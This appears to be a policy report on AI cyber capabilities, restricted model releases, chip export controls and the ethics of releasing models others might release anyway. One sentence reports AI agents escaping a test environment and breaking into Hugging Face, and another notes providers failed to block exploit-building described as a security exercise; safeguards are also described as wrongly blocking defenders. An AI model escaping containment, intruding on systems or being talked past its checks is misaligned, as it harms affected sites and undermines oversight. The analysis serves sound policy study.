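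Lambert's argument depends on GLM-5.3 being as good as Mythos Preview, and the evidence on that is mixed. The two models scored almost the same in Anthropic's test of attacks on Chrome's code. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 also solved four of 100 difficult exploit tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved none. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, though on this point its results support Lambert. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many hacking tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses this index to put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If Barry is right, no open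 model had matched Mythos Preview by August, and a quiet September is little evidence of what would have happened if one had.

A bigger problem is that defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. If the weights had come out in April, defenders would have had no head start. We'd expect a quiet September if Lambert is right, but also if early patching had removed the most dangerous flaws. Saxe partly supports the second explanation. He says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far favoured defenders, and gives mass bug-fixing as one reason.

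But too few flaws are known to have been fixed for early patching to fully explain why harm stayed low. If only about 7% of the flaws in Anthropic's survey had patches by October, then patching kept harm low only if it covered most of the flaws that attackers would have wanted. That is possible, because partners such as Mozilla and Microsoft make some of the most widely used software, and a single browser fix can protect hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft's largest-ever update corrected more than 1,400 flaws, and Claude apparently helped to find many of them. Still, many of October's fixes came after GLM-5.3 was public, so they could not have protected people in September.

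Timing might also explain the lack of reported attacks. A month is a short time for criminals to learn a new tool, and victims may take months to notice a break-in or admit to it.

Even if Lambert is right, withholding the model may still have helped. An acceleration means more attacks each month, and a gang that misses four months of attacks doesn't make up for them later. If wide access to a Mythos-level model added 20 serious break-ins a month, keeping it from attackers for four and a half months would prevent 90, even if defenders did nothing with the time. His argument is much stronger against the fear of a sudden catastrophe, which might have justified far harsher restrictions.

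### From a flaw to an attack

A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 in the days before users receive the fix. It gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone who visited a malicious web page would have lost a file from their computer without clicking on anything.

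Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. None of the companies providing the model blocked the work, which Epoch had described to the model as a security exercise. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos Preview could do similar work for about $2,000 per exploit. The tasks were not identical, but about four months after Anthropic demonstrated this kind of work with a withheld model, it could be done cheaply with one that anybody can download.

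The test also shows that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A single flaw was not enough, because Firefox's other protections held. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its next release after Epoch reported it. Preparing and testing the setup cost over $100,000. The same approach failed against Chrome after roughly another $100,000 of spending. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page before their browsers updated, avoid detection, and find a use for the stolen files.

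Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look. Most of Epoch's costs were one-time costs of working out how to run the experiment, so another attacker with the same setup would pay much less per attempt. Criminals routinely spread malicious links. Ament and colleagues warn that the failure against Chrome is weak evidence that Chrome is safe from a better open model. But Mozilla's one fix should make all later attacks of this kind harder, and the researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

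The result complicates the case for early access, because Glasswing and Daybreak produce large numbers of fixes, and each published fix can point attackers to a flaw before users are safe. If a fix becomes public a week before it reaches users, an attacker who needs a month to understand it is too late, but one who needs two days has five days to exploit the flaw. The benefit of early access therefore depends partly on how quickly fixes reach users. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, and Epoch advises developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

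Websites are often much slower to update. Among 7.2 million large PHP sites, 46% of those that revealed their version were running one that PHP's developers no longer supported. Volunteers wrote emergency fixes for some of the older versions, but somebody still had to install them on each site.

### Did the limits handicap defenders?

Within days of the June order, dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it. They argued that the order would slow the people who find and fix flaws, and that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who organised the letter, told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and that its real strength was writing exploits.

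These two claims are in tension. If other models were nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders lost much when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter's conclusion follows only if defenders depended on those models more than attackers did. They may have, because companies that obey the law and use approved suppliers can't switch as freely as criminals can. The order also seems to have hurt the government itself. Zvi says in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that the NSA lost its access to Mythos because of it.

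The order was poorly suited to stopping the people it targeted. mtslive points out in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that Mythos helps amateurs most and is much less help to a rival state with hundreds of expert hackers. Ten days into the shutdown, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 (Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), so foreign hackers could download a capable model while American banks could not use Fable 5. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such capabilities from attackers. That view was premature in June. A co-founder of Semgrep, a security company whose tests had shown GLM-5.2 beating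 Claude at detecting one type of flaw, told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at writing exploits.

Eighteen days was too short to show up in any count of attacks or fixes, so we can't measure what the order achieved. But the order did show that a government can cut off everyone's access to a closed model at once, and defenders who rely on one now have to plan for that.

The longer-running complaint is that everyday safeguards block defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That month, more than 70 companies, including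 Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

Some researchers say the same of Daybreak Blue. They complain that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own test supports them on the most advanced work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) reports what share of requests for advanced offensive work each kind of user could get answered:

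| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| The standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red | 95% |

For this kind of work, vetted users of Daybreak Blue had barely any advantage over the public. But OpenAI designed that tier for reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks, which the test doesn't measure. Researchers who have to prove that a flaw is dangerous often need to build an exploit, but a hospital's security team may seldom need to.

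The developers have responded mainly by offering more access to people they can identify. In October Anthropic merged its programmes into one with three tiers. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, the sort of work Hugging Face was trying to do. The next adds authorised test attacks. The highest has the fewest limits and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together. In November OpenAI gave all Daybreak Red customers the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber and promised them GPT-6 Cyber within weeks. It also said it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models.

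This answers part of the complaint, because large organisations can now get most of what they asked for. Independent researchers still cannot use Anthropic's second tier, since only organisations can apply. Vetting also takes time that a small team may not have during an emergency. When the PHP flaws became public, the Internet Archive went offline, used Claude to write fixes for its old versions of PHP and ran simulated attacks with models on its own machines. It was back online within a day. It may not have needed Mythos, but it had access to both closed and open models.

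### What would separate the explanations

To judge what the restricted releases changed, we'd need to know which flaws defenders fixed before open models could find them. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 software from before April, without hints, and see how many of the flaws it finds that Glasswing partners fixed. They would have to exclude flaws whose fixes the model might have seen in training. If it found a large share of the remaining flaws, that would mean the partners closed off many of the attacks that became possible in August. If it mostly found other flaws, the early fixes did much less to stop its users.

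Even a high share might not be enough. Suppose that an attacker's model can find m flaws in a product, each of which would be enough for an attack, and that defenders have already fixed a share f of the flaws it could find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one still works is

1 − fᵐ

If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws, an attacker who can find one flaw has a 10% chance of success, while an attacker who can find ten has a 65% chance. The chances are lower when an attack needs two flaws together, as the recent Firefox attacks did. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox, which suggests that a strong model can find many, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for GLM-5.3.

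Anthropic already thinks models overlap a good deal in the bugs they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that the company will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws, starting with those it reports in January 2027. One of its reasons is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. More overlap makes it more dangerous to leave a known flaw unfixed, so early fixes become more valuable.

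The other missing information is which models attackers really used, and for what. Each explanation for the limited harm predicts something different:

| Why harm stayed limited | Flaws that early access fixed | What attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Early patching worked | GLM-5.3 can find many of them in old versions | Open models, often against flaws that no longer work |
| Mythos-level skill adds only modestly to harm | GLM-5.3 finds plenty of others that still work | Open models, with moderately more success |
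| Filters and logging kept attackers away | Makes little difference | Few AI tools at first, then a rapid move to open models |
| Criminals don't need new flaws | Makes little difference | Stolen passwords and old flaws, with or without AI |

More than one row can be true, because ransomware gangs and government hackers behave differently. The cases reported in the press can't show which rows are true. A developer can search its own logs for misuse of a closed model, but a hacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no such record, so open models are probably more common in real attacks than in reported ones. In November, Google found an attacker's unprotected server that held software for finding flaws and turning them into exploits. Investigators who find a server like that can sometimes see which model was running. If they published it each time, we would learn whether attackers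 were using models that companies had withheld, models they sold, or models anyone could download.

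## Do export controls on computing hold back rival states?

A government that can't buy a technology can try to make it, as several did under nuclear supply controls. It can also use smugglers, rent what it needs abroad, or push its companies to buy local products. Foreigners responded in several of these ways when the United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s and of AI chips to China in 2022.

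### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, mainly because foreigners who used it were harder to spy on. Companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. The web browser Netscape therefore had a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying possible keys on more than a hundred computers.

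Anyone abroad who wanted stronger encryption could already get it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as one, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

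The government relaxed the rules in stages. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of almost any strength to most countries after a review. Software companies had complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, online shopping needed secure browsers, and a federal appeals court had ruled that computer code is a form of speech.

No reliable public estimate exists of how long the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. For someone who looked for PGP, the delay was close to zero. But most people used whatever came with their browser, so for ordinary foreign users the delay was about five years. The NSA may have learned a lot from careless targets in that time, though what it read is secret. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on the weak "export" encryption of the 1990s, which programmers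 had never removed.

### Controls on chips since 2022

The weights of an AI model are software and can be copied as easily as PGP, but chips have to be manufactured. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips use. A government with influence over these few companies can reduce the supply of chips.

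| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips above certain calculation and connection speeds, and equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| January 2025 | Issues the Diffusion Framework, which sets limits for most of the world |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
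| May 2025 | Announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Framework |
| July 2025 | Lifts the restrictions on the H20 |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of foreign data centres to Chinese companies, and formally withdraws the Diffusion Framework |

The first rules were easy to design around. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips but left their calculation speed almost unchanged. It sold about 240,000 of these chips in China before the 2023 rules stopped the sales, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Nvidia then sold about 1.5 million H20s, which calculate at only about 15% of the speed of an H200 but have plenty of fast memory, so they are poor for training a model but good for running one.

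The Diffusion Framework would have given allies easy access to computing power, denied it to rivals, and set quotas for everyone else. It also covered the weights of some advanced models. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that when the Commerce Department withdrew the framework, it cited the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy but said little about the threats the framework was supposed to reduce.

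By late 2026, China was blocking more of Nvidia's H200 chips than the United States was. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The United States still bars sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. President Trump said he would allow those sales in two or three years, when the chips are out of date (The Straits Times, *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*).

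The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. US officials had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because of the risk of smuggling. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that data centres already serving these companies have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule doesn't explain how officials will decide.

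### How much computing China has

Call the computing power that Chinese companies have now C₁, and what they would have had without controls C₀. The effect of the controls is C₀ − C₁, but even C₁ is hard to count. Analysts usually measure both in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare a chip's maximum calculation speed with that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk added up four sources:

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range |
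|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second article by ChinaTalk started from how much computing China's AI industry seems to need and also got 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately, but both had to guess at important numbers, so the close match is probably partly luck.

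The amount of smuggling is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and another from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. Indictments and news investigations account for almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch guessed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived. Its total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

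Trade records suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The figure for rented chips is even less certain. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think tank's estimate that renting could provide a quarter of China's computing by the end of 2026, but ChinaTalk puts the current share at over a third. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data abroad. This doubt seems overstated, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it hardly matters if the researchers are in another country.

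Stockpiles delay the effect of the controls. Chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2023 still provide computing power equivalent to about 217,000 H100 chips. Chinese companies also stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, which let Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, keep building them for longer.

### A path without controls

To estimate C₀, we have to assume what Chinese companies would have bought. One starting point is Nvidia's 2023 statement that China and a few other restricted countries had usually provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch puts the world's total at about 20 million H100e, so a Chinese share of 20% would be 4 million.

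We can also convert lost computing into lost time. Suppose that the computing used to train the best models quadruples every year, which is close to the long-run trend, and that computing is all that limits Chinese developers. The delay in years is then

delay = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln 4

| China's share without controls | Computing without controls | Reduction due to controls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
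| 15% | 3 million H100e | 7% | Under 1 month |
| 20% | 4 million H100e | 30% | 3 months |
| 25% | 5 million H100e | 44% | 5 months |

These figures are rough, because the uncertainty in C₁ alone is larger than the reduction in any row. A 20% share may also be too high, because American companies' spending has grown so much since 2023. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. He blamed both the controls and a lack of capital for Chinese developers' shortage of computing. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company that can't get chips also can't serve the customers whose payments would fund more chips.

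The calculation also treats all computing as equally useful. By ChinaTalk's count, just over half of China's computing is smuggled or rented abroad, and Chinese companies would have had much less reason to smuggle or rent it without the controls. Smuggled chips cost up to twice the normal price, and Nvidia won't repair them. The United States can cut off access to rented chips, and is now trying to. The controls therefore made China's computing more expensive and less reliable even where they did not reduce the amount.

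### Did Chinese developers lose computing they would have used?

Buyers who pay smugglers a large premium would presumably have bought more chips at the normal price. In 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy only weakened Nvidia chips, but they still received about a million of them, while Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip, according to Epoch AI. The president of the internet company Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

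The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the same rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If that is roughly right, Chinese companies had been planning to rent a great deal of computing. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for its chips. When supply is this short, a chip denied to China probably goes to a company in America or an allied country, so the controls may widen the computing gap between America and China by more than they reduce China's total.

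The main evidence against the claim that export controls hold China back is the stock of H200s in Hong Kong, which the Chinese government is keeping out of the mainland. These chips amount to about 600,000 H100 equivalents, more than all the foreign chips that China had bought legally by ChinaTalk's count. Lifting the American restrictions on the H200 today would therefore probably change little. But China wants to end its dependence on American chips partly because the United States has shown that it will cut off the supply, so we can't infer from China's refusal in 2026 what it would have done if the controls had never existed.

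### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huawei has produced about 1.25 million AI chips since the start of 2024, and at least nine other Chinese companies also sell AI chips. The controls gave all these companies customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China had already set up a large state investment fund in 2014 to build its own chip industry, and Huawei was selling AI chips before 2022. To say how much the controls added, we would have to know how fast the industry would have grown without them.

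Even if the controls caused all of this production, it would replace only part of what China lost. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese companies would have bought 20% of Nvidia's output without the controls, Huawei can replace at most a fifth of those purchases. All Chinese chipmakers together can replace at most about a quarter.

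The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese production, and forecast that the manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to make processors for a large domestic market. Epoch's low figure and this forecast may both be right, because an AI chip needs fast memory as well as a processor, and memory seems to be the bottleneck. Epoch thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If Chinese companies learn to make enough memory, the controls on finished chips will matter much less.

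The erosion argument therefore depends heavily on separate controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Wiblin in 2025 that restricting the equipment was the sound part of the original plan. She thought the government had implemented it poorly and had shifted its attention to the chips. Restricting chips without restricting the equipment gives Chinese factories more customers and leaves them free to expand.

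Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. A common version of this argument is that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, replies that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington sells, and that China makes so few chips that American ones would simply add to its total. Beijing's handling of the H200 supports the first claim, but it might have acted differently in 2021, before it had reason to expect a ban.

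The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 chips. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek's R1 and a Tencent model as proof that developers can build leading systems on chips that comply with the controls. But DeepSeek used H800s, which calculate about as fast as the restricted H100, so its success owes as much to a badly drafted rule as to the pressure to use chips efficiently. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, and American developers with more chips can use them too. Efficiency therefore doesn't by itself close the gap between a developer with many chips and one with few.

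### What strong Chinese models can tell us

The quality of Chinese models doesn't show that the controls have failed, though people often cite it as proof. Open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by several months. The controls may have added only a few of those months, and the models would look strong with or without such a short delay. The gap doesn't prove that the controls work, because a lack of money could also explain it. Copying from American models could also hide some of the controls' effect.

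Some Chinese developers appear to have used export-controlled chips for their recent models. A model's weights start as random numbers, and the way a developer generates them depends slightly on the chip. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looked for traces of those numbers in published weights. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

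The match shows which chip a developer used to start a model, and the developer probably used the same kind for the rest of the training. The match can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since renting Blackwells in Malaysia was generally legal at the time. If these developers needed Blackwells to keep up, their success shows that the controls leaked, and better enforcement might make them more effective. But the newest Z.AI and Alibaba models that the study could match to a chip still matched Hoppers, so Blackwells were not essential for a strong model.

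These training runs were also small compared with China's total computing. The study estimates that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. At 2.5 H100e each, that is at most 7,500 H100e, or under 0.3% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers, so a shortage still hurts them. But a government can't expect to prevent a training run this small by cutting a country's computing by a third.

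### Limiting a rival or denying a capability

Toner said there had been little clarity or agreement about what the controls were for. The November rule lists reasons including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and military uses of AI. These reasons cover two goals that need separate tests. One is to limit who can train the most capable models at any given time, and how many copies of them a rival can run. The other is to keep a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network, away from small groups.

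The first goal depends on how much computing each country has relative to the other, and the controls plausibly affect that. The Institute for Progress estimates that if China could neither import nor smuggle chips, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing produced in 2026 as China. Smuggling does happen, so the actual advantage is smaller. Anthropic argues that tighter controls could secure a large American lead by 2028, though it competes with the Chinese developers that the controls would weaken.

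The threshold in the November rule fits this goal. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. On the estimates above, training Kimi K3 with that many chips would take nearly two years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres, but the rule counts linked data centres together, and training across unconnected ones is much harder.

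The same threshold does nothing to stop a small group from running an open model on a server or two. Gupta and Reddie add that some military uses hardly need large-scale computing. Ukraine's army runs models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models on cheap processors, and a Chinese dataset exists for training a small model to find the radars and missiles on American destroyers. They conclude that governments should test what a system can do instead of counting the chips behind it. This is a good objection to using chip controls against every kind of dangerous AI. It is a weaker objection to using them to slow the most capable general models, such as those behind the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, because these take a great deal of computing to develop.

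Chip controls can still help indirectly with the second goal, because delaying Chinese developers also delays the open models that criminals use. If defenders fix half of their remaining weaknesses every three months, a three-month delay halves the number left when an open model arrives. Toner thinks trying to stop such models from spreading at all is a losing battle, and would use the time before they spread to build defences.

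## If someone else will release it anyway, does holding back matter?

A government can make chips harder for its rivals to get, but an AI developer controls only its own releases. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, the developer may conclude that withholding its own would lose it customers and protect nobody. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If we don't release this capability, someone else will.
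2. So the same harm will happen whether we release it or not.
3. We have a duty to hold back only if holding back would reduce harm.
4. So we have no duty to hold back.

Politicians have long defended arms exports by arguing that another supplier would step in. In 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that if the country closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*). Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks it often fails to justify sales to oppressive regimes.

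Holding back doesn't matter if the harm would be the same either way and duties depend only on harm. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a developer is often right that someone else will release the capability. But the harm will be the same only if the other release comes at the same time, reaches the same people and has the same safeguards.

### The scientist who takes the job

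In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but he correctly believes that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Most of us wouldn't accept this excuse from a hired killer, but Glover, who judged acts by their consequences, found it very hard to refute.

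Glover distinguished this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each of the hundred villagers, so each does as much harm in total as the week before.

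This way of dividing up harm works when harm grows by degrees, but not for an election, where one vote changes nothing unless it decides the result. A developer whose model makes attacks slightly easier is like one of the bandits, while one whose model duplicates a model everybody can already download is more like a voter in a landslide.

A common reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thought this question was little help. A proper description of the scientist's choice includes the equally qualified replacement waiting for the job. If every scientist in that position accepted, the outcome would be the same as if they all refused and their replacements accepted. Ignoring what others will do can lead to terrible advice, such as that a country that deters its enemies with weapons should disarm,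 even though its enemies won't and may destroy it.

Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work and campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite, and his refusal may influence his colleagues. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less." But he admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might have little influence and a lot to lose, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Frontier model developers are few and closely watched, so they are more like Russell.

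The effect of holding back a model also includes whatever a rival gives up to replace it. A rival that hurries to fill the gap has to use engineers and chips that it would have used for something else. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) similarly argues that it is too simple to compare a person with whoever would take the job instead, because the replacement would leave another job, which someone else would then fill.

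Other critics argue that it can be wrong to take part in something terrible even if it will happen anyway, because duties don't depend only on how much harm an act adds. Glover named this view after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way, but objected that they may put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) considers similar objections, based on harm and on integrity, to taking a morally controversial job to give the earnings to charity. A developer could have a duty not to release a dangerous capability even if holding back prevented no harm, so the existence of that duty doesn't show how much restraint achieves.

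### Two developers, either of whom is enough

Suppose that two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models, and that either release would be enough to cause the harm.

| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | Harm | Harm |
| A holds back | Harm | No harm |

If two developers are both going to release the same dangerous capability, neither can prevent the harm by holding back alone, but they can prevent it if both hold back. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because the harm has more than one sufficient cause. Their usual example is two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him.

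In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that he assumed there was an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for each act when only the set's total effect is known. Parfit soon changed his mind for different reasons. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote of his earlier appeal to group effects, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He compared people who can improve the outcome only by acting together to two walkers in a flat valley who can reach higher ground only by moving together.

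Parfit thought people should choose whatever has the best expected outcome, given what they have reason to believe others will do. For A, that depends on r, the chance that B holds back if A does. If D is the damage, then

expected harm averted by A = r × D

What B would do after A released doesn't matter, because the harm would already have happened. If n other developers decide independently and each holds back with probability r, A's restraint averts an expected harm of rⁿ × D, where D is the harm from a release. If each is 50% likely to hold back, A averts half the expected harm when there is one other developer but only 3% when there are five. If each is 90% likely to hold back, A averts 59% even with five. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and persuading one rival to hold back may help persuade the rest.

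A developer seldom knows that someone else will release the same capability. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) shows why that uncertainty matters, using the example of a shop that orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order should therefore expect to add one chicken. Similarly, if releasing a capability would cause 1,000 deaths, and there is a 5% chance that nobody else would release it, holding back averts 50 expected deaths.

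This reasoning does not support restraint once an equivalent model is public. Kagan also rejects assigning each contributor an equal share of the result. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares credit each person with five lives, so the fifth would seem right to stay with the group instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die. Dividing blame equally among ten developers with identical models would be just as misleading about what one of them could prevent.

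### When the other release is later or different

Developers rarely finish equivalent models on the same day. Suppose that developer A could release a capability in January, B in March and C in September, and that C will not hold back.

| Who holds back | First release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January, by A | None |
| B only | January, by A | None |
| A only | March, by B | 2 months |
| A and B | September, by C | 8 months |

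Holding back achieves nothing if B does it alone, but it adds six months of delay if A has already held back. If a developer considers only the two months it can gain alone, it may give up a chance at eight. Defenders can use that delay, so it is a mistake to treat it as worthless because someone else will release the model anyway.

The other release may also have different safeguards. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an attacker who wanted similar help had to get past the filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and risk leaving a record. If Anthropic had published its model's weights instead, the attacker would have faced neither obstacle.

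A developer can also use this difference to argue for release. If it withdraws a carefully monitored model, its users may move to a rival's unmonitored one. This increases harm only if attackers would use the monitored model when both are available. Some careless attackers may, because they use whatever is popular, but a serious attacker has good reason to choose the model without logs. The argument is stronger if the monitored model would take so many customers from the rival that the rival never releases its own.

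Developers who say their releases make no difference to the harm have to apply the same reasoning to the benefits. If someone else would supply the capability anyway, ordinary users would still get most of the benefits, so a company can't count the full benefits of its model while discounting the harm.

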